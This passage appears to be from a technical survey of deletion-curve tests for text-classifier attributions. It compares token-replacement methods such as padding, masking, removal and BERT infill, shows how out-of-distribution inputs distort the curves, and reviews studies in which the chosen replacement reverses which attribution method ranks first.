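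A classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 for the positive class. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers it to 0.890. A tester who mistakenly treated this as removing the comma would conclude that the comma contributed 0.089.

Pham and colleagues kept the name "zero" when they repeated the experiment. Their introduction describes leave-one-out methods that replace a token's embedding with zeros, but they implemented their "zero" variant with the padding token. Hase and colleagues set the embedding itself to a vector of zeros, so the "zero" results in these papers don't come from the same operation.

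Replacing a token with the padding token gives the same token embedding as setting the embedding to zero if the padding token's embedding is itself fixed at zero. Some software lets a developer fix it that way, but pre-trained models don't necessarily follow that convention, so a tester would have to check.

Writing a zero into the list of token numbers is even riskier with other models. Token zero is the opening token in RoBERTa's vocabulary and the exclamation mark in GPT-2's, so with GPT-2 the same code would turn the example into "a sometimes! film".

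### Infill

Infill puts an ordinary word in the gap, which keeps the length and the positions and gives the model only tokens it has met many times. The tester usually gets the word from a second model. Kim and colleagues put a mask token at the position and had BERT assign a probability to each word that might stand there. They then inserted the candidates one by one, ran the classifier on each version, and averaged the outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

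```
output without the token = sum over candidates w of
                           P(w | rest of the sentence) × f(sentence with w inserted)
```

When infill replaces the comma in "clearly, great fun", one candidate is "a", which has a probability of 0.009 and gives a classifier output of 0.977. Another is "not", which has a probability of 0.002 and lowers the output to 0.457. Infill can therefore introduce new evidence. Averaging over the candidates keeps one unlikely word from dominating the result, but inserting a single sampled word does not.

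BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so averaging over all of them takes 30,522 runs of the classifier for one missing token. Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which left 791 on average and hardly changed the scores. Pham and colleagues used the ten most likely words, which covered 81% of the probability on SST-2. Hase and colleagues drew ten samples for each altered text, and infill was still more than ten times slower than their other replacements.

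Infill's main weakness is that it can restore the word it was meant to replace. Pham and colleagues give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." With "hot" masked, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The infilled sentence is therefore almost always the original, and the classifier's output barely changes even if the classifier relies heavily on the word. This small change is a reasonable measure of what the word adds to its context, but it is misleading as a test of whether the classifier uses the word.

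Infill also gets harder as more words are deleted, because each guess depends on the others and the second model has less text to work from. Kim and colleagues stopped their deletion curves at 20% of the tokens for this reason.

### Words, fragments and characters

So far, each word has been one token. Suppose a tokeniser splits "enjoyable" into "enjoy" and "##able", where "##" marks a fragment that continues a word. Removing "enjoy" from "an enjoyable film" leaves "an ##able film", which reads as "anable film". The tokeniser might never produce that sequence from real text. Masking only "enjoy" avoids this, but "##able" is still a strong hint about what is missing.

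Replacing whole words solves this problem, but the tester must then choose how many mask tokens to insert. If a word has three fragments, inserting three mask tokens reveals how long the word was, and inserting one shifts everything after it. If the tester removes the word instead, deleting its tokens from the tokenised list can give a different sequence from deleting the word from the raw text and tokenising again.

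Papers differ in the unit of text they replace. Saifullah and colleagues replaced whole words. Hase and colleagues split each text at the spaces and tokenised every word separately, according to the *Supplement to "The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods"*. When they compared replacements, they picked individual tokens at random, so one fragment of a word could be replaced while the rest stayed.

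Replacing a single character can also change the tokens around it. Han and Kim (2026) measured this in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They used models that take a sequence of DNA nucleotides, written as the letters A, C, G and T, and predict whether a particular protein binds to it. Testers often delete a nucleotide by replacing it with N, the usual letter for an unknown one.

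One of the models, DNABERT-2, has a byte-pair tokeniser, which merges frequent strings of letters into single tokens. Writing an N inside such a string breaks it up. The other model, HyenaDNA, gives each nucleotide its own token. Han and Kim overwrote positions in 20 random sequences of 512 nucleotides and counted the tokens:

| Nucleotides replaced by N | Average tokens, DNABERT-2 | Tokens, HyenaDNA |
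|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.5 | 513 |
| 20 | 142.3 | 513 |
| 50 | 186.2 | 513 |
| 100 | 253.1 | 513 |
| 300 | 445.9 | 513 |
| all | 514.0 | 513 |

After 300 replacements, DNABERT-2's input is four times as long as it was at the start. Its deletion curve therefore mixes the loss of evidence with a complete change in how the tokeniser divides the sequence, while HyenaDNA's does not. The two curves are not comparable, even if the tester replaces the same nucleotides for both models.

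Han and Kim argue, though they did not measure it, that the lengthening compresses the differences between attribution methods, since it happens whatever order the tester follows. They also note that the number of tokens depends on which positions the tester replaces, which weakens the argument. By rough arithmetic, 20 adjacent Ns would add about half as many tokens as 20 scattered ones. A method that picks out one compact stretch of DNA would therefore lengthen the input less than one that picks scattered nucleotides, which could widen the gap between their curves as easily as narrow it.

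They recommend that papers comparing models with different tokenisers state the unit of replacement. As a good example, they cite a 2026 study by Kurth and colleagues, which replaced whole tokens in DNABERT-2 and single nucleotides in another network, but kept the number of replaced nucleotides equal at each step.

The DNA experiments also show that N is no more neutral than a mask token. For the protein CTCF, the average output was 0.676 on the original sequences. It rose to 0.767 after 128 replacements and was 0.596, still a prediction of binding, when every letter was N. For another protein, TBP, a sequence of all Ns scored 0.187, but a sequence of random nucleotides scored 0.983. Neither input contains any of the original sequence, so the replacement alone determines whether the TBP curve ends near the bottom or the top of the scale.

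### The replacements compared

The table describes a BERT-style classifier, except for the last column. It assumes that the tester replaces one token at a time.

| Replacement | Length kept | Positions of other tokens kept | Occurs in pre-training | Occurs in fine-tuning | Available in decoder-only models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | no | no, later tokens shift | ordinary tokens, unusual combinations | same, though some datasets include fragments | yes |
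| Mask token | yes | yes | yes, about 12% of positions | normally no | usually not |
| Unknown token | yes | yes | rarely | rarely | often not |
| Padding token, attention on | yes | yes, with exceptions such as RoBERTa | normally no | normally no | only if the vocabulary has one |
| Attention masking | yes | yes | only for padding, usually at the end | only for padding, usually at the end | yes, except for the last token |
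| Zero embedding | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Infill | yes | yes | ordinary words, some random ones | ordinary words, possibly in unusual combinations | yes, with a source of words |

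## How unfamiliar inputs distort the curve

Most replacements produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution text. The classifier's output may then fall partly because the text is unusual, and not only because information was lost.

### From images to text

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that overwriting pixels breaks machine learning's usual assumption that a model's inputs in use resemble its training data. ResNet-50, an image classifier, had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet photographs, which fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most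 of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network had never learned to use such images.

Hooker and colleagues concluded only that a steep fall without retraining might come from the change in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits them with the stronger result that this change can entirely explain an attribution's apparent faithfulness. The ImageNet figures can't show that because they come from random deletion.

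A second experiment comes closer. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

```
x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10        label = 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0
```

Here z is the signal, η is a random number that affects all 16 features, and ε is small independent noise. The vector a is zero outside the first four features. A linear model fitted to this data soon lost accuracy when features were deleted in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones, so the test made a useless ranking look informative. Retraining the model at each stage kept accuracy from falling until all twelve were gone.

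But the ranking was still useful as a description of the trained model. The shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal, so the model has to cancel it out, and it does this partly with the twelve features that carry no information about the label. Deleting them leaves the noise in the sum, so the original model did depend on them. Retraining therefore tests what can be learned from the data rather than whether the ranking is faithful to the original model.

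Kim and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet raised the problem for text. They expected the error to bias importance scores upward, because neural networks tend to give lower probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, so replacing even a trivial token lowers the output and makes the token look important. Across 500 explanations, words that the dataset tagged as neutral had an average score of 0.175 with the padding token and 0.053 with infill. Some of this gap may come from infill itself, which often restores a predictable word.

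### What a score should reflect

Hase and colleagues found the objection incomplete. For a trained model, the changed tokens certainly caused the fall, because the tester changed nothing else. Asking what the output would have been if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

Hase and colleagues suggest that people who see a word marked as important expect to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. If the training data contained nothing like the altered text, the model's output on that text depends more on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the developer's settings. They call a score based on such output "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

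Their single-word classifier shows how this can happen. It scores each word by subtracting its output for a lone mask token from its output for the word. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random seed, and both models give "decent" a 0.60 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.30 and the other gives it 0.80. "Decent" then scores +0.30 in the first run and −0.20 in the second, although both models give the word the same output. Within each run, the ranking of the words doesn't change, because the same number is subtracted from every word's output.

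The argument relies on a claim about readers' expectations that Hase and colleagues propose but do not test. They acknowledge that the random seed also affects outputs on ordinary text, so its effect on damaged text differs only in degree. A developer who wants to know how a particular model behaves on damaged text might also welcome a score that includes the effects of its seed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of faithfulness, under which an attribution can be faithful only with respect to alterations that the model's training covered. By that definition, a deletion curve for an ordinary classifier doesn't measure faithfulness if the replacement is new to the model. Hase and colleagues allow for degrees of unfamiliarity, so it makes sense for them to compare replacements.

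### Five replacements compared

They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds on the film reviews of SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and replaced them in five ways. Because they could not observe unfamiliarity directly, they used accuracy as a stand-in. With the same tokens missing, the replacement that gives the highest accuracy should be the least unfamiliar to the model.

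| Replacement | Accuracy compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Attention masking and mask token | The two best. The better of them led the third-best replacement by up to 1.61 points (BERT, SNLI), 2.42 (BERT, SST-2), 4.72 (RoBERTa, SST-2) and 5.48 (RoBERTa, SNLI) |
| Removal | Up to 4.72 points below attention masking (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero embedding | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
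| Infill | Regularly more than 10 points below the best |

Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token for models trained in the ordinary way. The differences between replacement methods almost disappeared when they also trained the classifiers on altered texts.

SST-2's training data includes many sentence fragments, so one might expect removal to have done better there than it did. Infill's result is more surprising, since infill is meant to produce natural text, but two things other than unfamiliar inputs could have lowered its accuracy. First, Hase and colleagues altered each text ten times for the other replacements and took the majority prediction. Infill was too slow for that, so they altered each text only once, according to the *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”*. A vote over ten altered versions draws on more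 of the original text than a single version does. Second, if infill replaces "superb" with "dull", the classifier may get the label wrong even if the sentence resembles its training data.

The accuracy measure can also err in the other direction, because a replacement that reveals something about the missing word would score well. The results are better evidence against zero embeddings than against infill.

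### Early falls and narrow gaps

If unfamiliar text lowers the output, the curve falls early for any ranking, which leaves less room for a good ranking to stand out. In the invented example below, altered text pulls the output 50%, 70%, 80% and then 90% of the way towards 0.30 as the share of replaced tokens grows.

| Share replaced | Ranking A, lost information only | Random order, lost information only | Ranking A, with the pull | Random order, with the pull |
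|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Average fall, 20% to 80% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Both rankings now have a larger AOPC, but the gap between them is less than a third of what it was. A tester can observe only the last two columns. The "lost information" columns are hypothetical because, as Hase and colleagues explain, no trained model produces them.

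Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found an extreme case in images. When they blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. The predictions changed at about the same rate whether the researchers ranked the patches by the network's own LIME scores, by those of a copy trained with another seed, by those of a different kind of network, or at random.

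Jain and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which treats each patch of an image as a token, so they could drop patches from its input altogether. Removing patches in the order given by the transformer's own LIME scores changed its predictions fastest, while removing them in random order changed few predictions. Some of the difference between the two networks may come from the rankings, because LIME also hides parts of the image, and blacked-out patches could have distorted the ResNet's scores before the test began.

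Jain and colleagues say that words are easy to remove from sentences, unlike parts of images. However, when they removed image patches from a transformer's input, the remaining patches kept their position information. The equivalent for text is therefore attention masking, which preserves the positions of the remaining words, rather than removal.

Unfamiliar inputs do not always lower the output. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91% confident about an image of random noise. Kim and colleagues may be right about the average, but an individual curve can stay flat or rise because the model happens to give the unfamiliar input a high score for the predicted class.

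The direction of the distortion can depend on the class. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show that a brain-scan classifier shifts towards "healthy" as they black out parts of the image, even when the tumour is still visible. With such a model, the curve for a scan classified as "tumour" would fall early whatever the ranking, while the curve for a "healthy" scan would hardly move. The average over a test set would then depend on how many scans of each kind it contained.

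A deletion curve can also be flat for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a large language model may rely on knowledge from its training instead of the input text, in which case masking the text has little effect on the model's output.

### Words far from the replacement

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, describe another bias. If the tester replaces words with the padding token, the test favours attribution methods that select words whose embeddings are far from the padding token's. A rough calculation shows why. If r is the replacement's embedding, e is the word's embedding and g is the gradient of the output at that position, then:

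```
change in output ≈ g · (r − e)
```

To a first-order approximation, the change in the model's output when a word is replaced with the padding token depends on how sensitive the model is to that position and how far the embedding moves. A word whose embedding was identical to the padding token's would produce no change, however much the model relied on it. The approximation holds only for small moves, and replacing a whole word usually makes a large one, so it explains why the replacement token might bias the deletion curve but not how much the bias matters.

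Amara and colleagues do not measure this effect. They credit the observation to Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), who proposed testing attributions with small adversarial changes instead of replacements in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. Amara and colleagues also describe the distant words as semantically dissimilar to the replacement, which is doubtful for padding because training rarely gives the padding token a meaning. Its distance from a word may reflect something else, such as how common the word is. Attention masking and removal avoid this particular bias because they insert no embedding.

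### When the order of methods changes

Researchers mostly use deletion curves to compare attribution methods, and a distortion that lowers every curve equally doesn't affect the comparison. For two rankings A and B:

```
AOPC(A) − AOPC(B) = difference in the average fall from lost information
                  + difference in the average fall from unfamiliarity
```

If unfamiliarity lowers the output by an amount that depends only on the number of missing tokens, the second difference is zero and the distortion doesn't change the order. Subtracting the AOPC of a random order, as some testers do, then removes the distortion completely.

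A shared pull towards one value, as in the table, is less safe because it shrinks the later gaps more than the early ones. Suppose A's fall is larger than B's by 0.05 at an early step and smaller by 0.10 at a late step, so B has the larger average fall. If the pull leaves half of the early gap and a tenth of the late one, the gaps become 0.025 and 0.010, and A has the larger average fall instead.

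The order of the methods can also change if one of them picks tokens whose removal makes the text more unusual. Suppose ranking B favours punctuation and function words. Lost information alone would give B an average fall of 0.34, less than A's 0.41. But the text becomes ungrammatical sooner, so the pull towards 0.30 is stronger and B's fall reaches 0.57, compared with 0.54 for A. Subtracting a random baseline wouldn't correct the order, because it reduces both falls by the same amount.

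The order changed on one of Hase and colleagues' datasets and stayed the same on another. They used attention masking to compute sufficiency for both ordinary BERT classifiers and classifiers trained on altered texts. The figures below are in percentage points, and lower is better. Anchors searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

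| Method | SNLI, ordinary training | SNLI, altered texts added | BoolQ, ordinary training | BoolQ, altered texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 11.98 | 6.07 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 2.15 | −1.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 20.78 | 9.05 |

On SNLI, Anchors beats LIME by eight points with ordinary training but loses by four when the models are also trained on altered texts. On BoolQ, the order stays the same. The SNLI reversal is larger than the reported uncertainty, but familiarity with the altered texts may not be the only reason for it, because the extra training produced different models and each method computed new attributions for them.

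In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) changed the order without changing the model's predictions on ordinary reviews. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was an original text, only the top-ranked 10% of its tokens, or the text without those tokens. The system sent original texts to the usual classifier and, for the others, output whatever probability would give the best score.

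| Scores from | Comprehensiveness, classifier alone | Comprehensiveness, with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, attention weights moved from last to first among the three real methods, and random scores did better than LIME did without it. No ordinary classifier would behave this way by accident, but the experiment proves that a model's behaviour on ordinary text doesn't determine its comprehensiveness scores. It also shows that altered texts are easy to recognise, even when only a tenth of the tokens are missing.

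### Measurements since 2022

Kim, Hase, Jain and their colleagues worked with models far smaller than current language models. More recent papers often repeat the objection without testing it again. *Noiser* (2025), for example, says that even a minor change to a token or its embedding can make a text unfamiliar, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) cites earlier work on the problem.

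Sridhar and colleagues did test a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It answered multiple-choice medical questions while they replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". Their measure of bias compares how often the model chooses each answer on altered and original questions:

```
bias = sum over answers c of P_altered(c) × log [P_altered(c) / P_original(c)]
```

If the model normally chose each of four answers 25% of the time, but on altered questions chose the first 55% of the time and the others 15% each, the bias would be 0.20 (using natural logarithms). In the reported experiments, which also covered images and tables, bias rose with the share of the input replaced. A linear correction to the model's output scores reduced the bias.

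If a simple correction to the outputs is enough, much of the distortion may be a common shift that doesn't change how the methods rank. But the evidence for this is limited. Sridhar and colleagues fitted the correction to recover the model's original answers, so it would probably have restored the answer frequencies whatever had disturbed them. Their measure can also count sensible behaviour as bias. When the whole question has been replaced, a model does best by always choosing the most common answer, which changes the frequencies even if the replacement is familiar.

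Testers still use unfamiliar replacements with newer models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites sentences in prompts to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops. Its method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets. Chance is unlikely to explain these wins, but a replacement that favours the kind of sentence the method selects could.

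## Experiments in which a new replacement reverses the ranking

In 2020, Kim and colleagues reported that their infill-based attribution method beat older ones on a deletion test. In 2021, two groups, Ju and colleagues and Pham and colleagues, repeated the comparison on BERT classifiers and found that the winner depended on what replaced the deleted words.

### A method and a test that both use BERT's guesses

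Kim and colleagues call their method input marginalisation. It is leave-one-out with infill, averaged over BERT's candidate words, and it scores each token on the log-odds scale:

```
score(i) = log2 odds[f(x)] − log2 odds[F_q({i})]        odds[p] = p / (1 − p)
```

Here F_q({i}) is the average output with token i infilled. If the original output is 0.98 and the average is 0.80, the token's score is 5.6 − 2.0 = 3.6.

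Kim and colleagues compared their new method, input marginalisation, with two other versions of leave-one-out, one using the padding token and the other the unknown token. They drew deletion curves up to 20% of the tokens, filling each gap with a word sampled from BERT to avoid unfamiliar inputs. A lower area under the curve is better. Averaged over 700 SST-2 sentences, the area was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for the padding token.

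They also checked the scores against SST-2's word-level sentiment tags. In 100 sentences, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the words tagged as positive when tokens were replaced by input marginalisation, and 64% when they were replaced with the padding token. This comparison measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human labels, rather than faithfulness to how the model made its prediction.

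The deletion experiment has a design weakness. The winning method and the test both replaced words with BERT's guesses, while the two losing methods used tokens that the test never inserted. Kim and colleagues also omitted the simplest alternative, leave-one-out by removal.

### Adding leave-one-out by removal

Pham and colleagues added that rival to the comparison, along with a second test. One test removed tokens, and the other replaced each token with the word BERT considered most likely in its place. Both stopped after 20% of the tokens. The experiments used SST-2 and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, and the SST-2 comparison was repeated with RoBERTa supplying the words. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

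| Dataset and source of infill | Replacement in the test | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out, padding token | Leave-one-out, unknown token | Leave-one-out, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | Removal | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, BERT | Infill | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Removal | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Infill | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
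| SST-2, RoBERTa | Removal | 0.4981 | 0.4524 | 0.4595 | 0.4416 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Infill | 0.4798 | 0.5037 | 0.5087 | 0.4998 |

Input marginalisation ranks first in all three infill rows and last in all three removal rows, where leave-one-out by removal ranks first. In the SST-2 rows with BERT, these two methods swap first and last place between the two tests, while the padding and unknown-token versions, whose replacements neither test uses, stay second and third.

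Some of the margins behind the reversal are small. On SST-2 with BERT, input marginalisation beats the padding token by only 0.005 in the infill test, compared with 0.031 in the original paper. To save time, Pham and colleagues averaged over BERT's ten most likely words. When they followed the original procedure more closely, the method's area was 0.482 instead of 0.492, so the shortcut changed the score by twice the 0.005 margin. The margins on e-SNLI are much larger, at 0.042 over the next-best method in the infill test and 0.141 between first and last in the removal test.

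### Why a likely substitute hides a word's importance

Suppose BERT gives the original word a probability p of filling its own gap. That share of the average is just the original output, so:

```
f(x) − F_q({i}) = (1 − p) × [f(x) − average output with the other candidates]
```

Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the fall cannot exceed 1 − p, however much the classifier relies on the word. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top guess matched the original word for 49% of tokens in SST, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with much longer texts. When it did match, BERT's average probability for it was between 0.81 and 0.86, and a probability of 0.81 limits the fall to 0.19.

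They apply this limit to input marginalisation's scores, but the limit holds for falls in probability, and the method uses log-odds. The table shows the difference in a hypothetical extreme case, where the classifier outputs 0.99 with the original word and 0.01 with any other.

| BERT's probability for the original word | Fall in probability | Log-odds score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 13.3 |
| 0.81 | 0.19 | 4.6 |
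| 0.9793 ("stepping" in "a good stepping stone") | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 0.9997 ("hot" in "hot air balloons") | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

Log-odds reduce the effect for moderately predictable words but hardly reduce it for "hot". Pham and colleagues also randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer three times, and the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time. Across SST-2, randomising that layer flipped the sign of 62% of the scores from input marginalisation and 71% of those from leave-one-out by removal.

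The ranking of leave-one-out by removal and input marginalisation can reverse when the classifier relies heavily on a word that BERT can guess from context. Leave-one-out ranks that word first, but an infill test puts the same word back, so the classifier's score doesn't fall. Input marginalisation ranks the word low and puts words that BERT can't guess first, which helps it in the infill test. In a removal test, the low ranking hurts it, because removing the word early would have lowered the score sharply.

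One possible fix is to exclude the original word from the average. Pham and colleagues point out that this fails when it is needed most, which is when BERT is almost certain of the original word. Every remaining candidate is then implausible, so the altered text is unfamiliar again.

They also doubted that a single deleted token needed to be replaced. Deleting one token lowered classification accuracy by 3.5 points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Replacing it with words predicted by BERT lowered accuracy by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points, respectively. These are averages over all tokens, though, so they could hide larger effects for the few tokens that matter.

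One experiment avoided deletion curves by deleting or infilling the top-ranked words in the training data and training new classifiers, as Hooker and colleagues did with pixels. Of six comparisons between input marginalisation and leave-one-out by removal, only one was statistically significant, and it favoured leave-one-out with 10% of the words removed (p = 0.037). With six comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

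Infill did help LIME, which removes about half the words at a time. A version of LIME that filled the gaps with words predicted by BERT beat the ordinary version in all nine retraining comparisons. In three of those comparisons, the test removed words without replacing them, as ordinary LIME does. Using the same replacement as the test therefore does not guarantee that a method will score better, at least when the classifier is retrained.

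### Three methods, each a winner

Ju and colleagues wanted to show that a tester could make any of three methods rank first. They trained a BERT classifier on SST-2, with 86.4% accuracy, and compared leave-one-out by removal, input marginalisation and HEDGE, a 2020 method by Chen, Zheng and Ji. HEDGE repeatedly splits a text at the points where its parts interact least. It scores each part by replacing all the other words with padding tokens and measuring how far the output is from the boundary between the two classes.

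The HEDGE paper tested attributions by removing words, and Kim and colleagues tested them by replacing words with infill. Ju and colleagues ran both tests, repeated each with the other's method, and then added a third version that used padding. AOPC here is the fall in the model's predicted probability when 20% of the words are removed or replaced.

| Test | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Input marginalisation | Winner |
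|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, important words removed (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.477 | Leave-one-out |
| Deletion area, important words removed (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.638 | 0.588 | Leave-one-out |
| AOPC, important words infilled (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.391 | Input marginalisation |
| Deletion area, important words infilled (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.702 | 0.617 | Input marginalisation |
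| "AOPC", unimportant words padded (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.978 | 0.928 | HEDGE |
| Area, unimportant words padded (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.984 | 0.874 | HEDGE |

The first four rows show the same reversal as Pham and colleagues' results. These rows differ only in the replacement, and changing it changes which method ranks first.

The last two rows come from a different kind of experiment. HEDGE had come last in all four earlier tests, so Ju and colleagues designed a test to suit it. They changed both the replacement and the choice of words to replace, using padding in place of the unimportant words instead of the important ones. The direction of the score also changed, because a good attribution should now leave the output high. The values near 1 therefore presumably record the confidence that remains, not the fall. This test is closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness,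 and scores for the two can disagree even when the replacement is the same. HEDGE's win shows how much freedom a tester has, but not that padding alone would have put HEDGE first.

A cleaner test would pad the important words, as the same group did in its next paper, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposed a method that clusters words, including words that are not next to each other, and compared it with five others on SST-2 and on MNLI, a sentence-pair dataset similar to SNLI. One of the five, L-Shapley, averages a word's contribution over combinations of nearby words. The table shows the fall in confidence, in percentage points, after replacing the top 20% of the words. It omits the method that came last in every column.

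| Method | SST-2, padded | SST-2, removed | MNLI, padded | MNLI, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 43.3 | 42.0 | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| L-Shapley | 41.0 | 45.6 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| LIME | 46.8 | 49.7 | 71.1 | 75.3 |
| HEDGE | 46.7 | 44.1 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| New clustering method | 60.6 | 53.7 | 76.3 | 74.8 |

Padding helps HEDGE relative to some of its rivals, though it doesn't put HEDGE first. On SST-2, HEDGE is level with LIME when the test pads words and more than five points behind when the test removes them. It also drops below L-Shapley on both datasets when the test switches from padding to removal.

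HEDGE beats leave-one-out here even when the test removes words, although it lost that comparison on SST-2 in the earlier paper. Both tests used the same replacement, so it can't explain the change. The classifiers differed, with an accuracy of 91.7% here and 86.4% in the earlier paper, and the implementations may have differed too. Neither paper gives a margin of error for these scores, so some of the smaller reversals could also come from the choice of classifier.

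### Why matching the test helps

Ju and colleagues argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. It scores a set of tokens by replacing them and measuring the change in the output. When the test removes a single token, the result is that token's leave-one-out score. In their view, the test therefore measures how similar an attribution is to leave-one-out, not how faithful it is.

For the first step, the argument can be made exact. If a ranking puts token i first, then:

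```
Fall at step one          = f(x) − F_q({i})
Leave-one-out score of i  = f(x) − F_q({i})
```

Leave-one-out ranks first the token whose replacement causes the largest fall. No other ranking can do better at step one if the test uses the same replacement. This holds for any model and any text, and therefore for averages over a dataset, but it doesn't show whether the replacement is sensible.

The result also covers input marginalisation. Log-odds rise with probability, so the token with the highest log-odds score is the one whose infill lowers the average output most. If a test samples words from the same BERT distribution, as Kim and colleagues' did, no method can beat input marginalisation at the first step on average, apart from small errors caused by skipping unlikely words. Another method can still do better by chance when only one word is sampled. Pham and colleagues' infill test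 inserted only the most likely word, so the guarantee does not strictly apply there, though the two procedures are very similar.

The guarantee fails from the second step onwards because tokens can interact. In this invented example, a review calls a film "dull", "tedious" and "long", and a classifier gives it a 0.90 probability of being negative.

| Words removed | Output |
|---|---|
| long | 0.80 |
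| tedious | 0.87 |
| dull | 0.88 |
| long, tedious | 0.76 |
| long, dull | 0.77 |
| tedious, dull | 0.30 |

Leave-one-out ranks "long" first and "tedious" second, and deleting words in that order lowers the output to 0.80 and then 0.76, an average fall of 0.12. Deleting "tedious" and then "dull" lowers it less at first, to 0.87, but then to 0.30, an average fall of 0.32. Leave-one-out doesn't find this order because it never removes both words at once. A direct search over rankings could find it.

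If tokens did not interact, the fall in the model's output from replacing any set of them would be the sum of their leave-one-out scores, and no method could beat leave-one-out at any step. The advantage of using the same replacement token in leave-one-out and in the test therefore depends on how strongly tokens interact and how many the test replaces. SST-2 examples in Pham and colleagues' study average about 20 tokens, so a 20% limit allows about four replacements. Leave-one-out is guaranteed to do best only at the first replacement, which is a quarter of the curve for these examples but would be one step in sixty for a text with 300 tokens.

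The clustering paper gives some evidence that leave-one-out's advantage can disappear. Ju and colleagues say only that leave-one-out erases a word, which could mean removing it or replacing it with padding. Either way, it finishes behind LIME, HEDGE and the clustering method at 20% of the words in all four columns of the table. The test measured the fall only at that point, after several words had gone, so it did not count leave-one-out's guaranteed first step separately.

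### A reversal with two words

An invented example shows how which ranking wins can change even when the attribution methods don't interact and the classifier stays the same. The text is "a complete waste of time", and the classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being negative. Ranking A puts "waste" first and "complete" second, and ranking B reverses them. The test replaces both words, one at a time, by removal or by infill.

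Removing "waste" leaves "a complete of time", and the output falls to 0.55. Removing "complete" leaves "a waste of time", which is still clearly negative, at 0.92. With infill, BERT gives nearly all its probability to "waste" as the missing word in "a complete ___ of time", so the output hardly changes. For "a ___ waste of time", BERT spreads its probability over more words, and candidates such as "pleasant" bring the average output down to 0.85.

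| Words replaced | Removal, ranking A | Removal, ranking B | Infill, ranking A | Infill, ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
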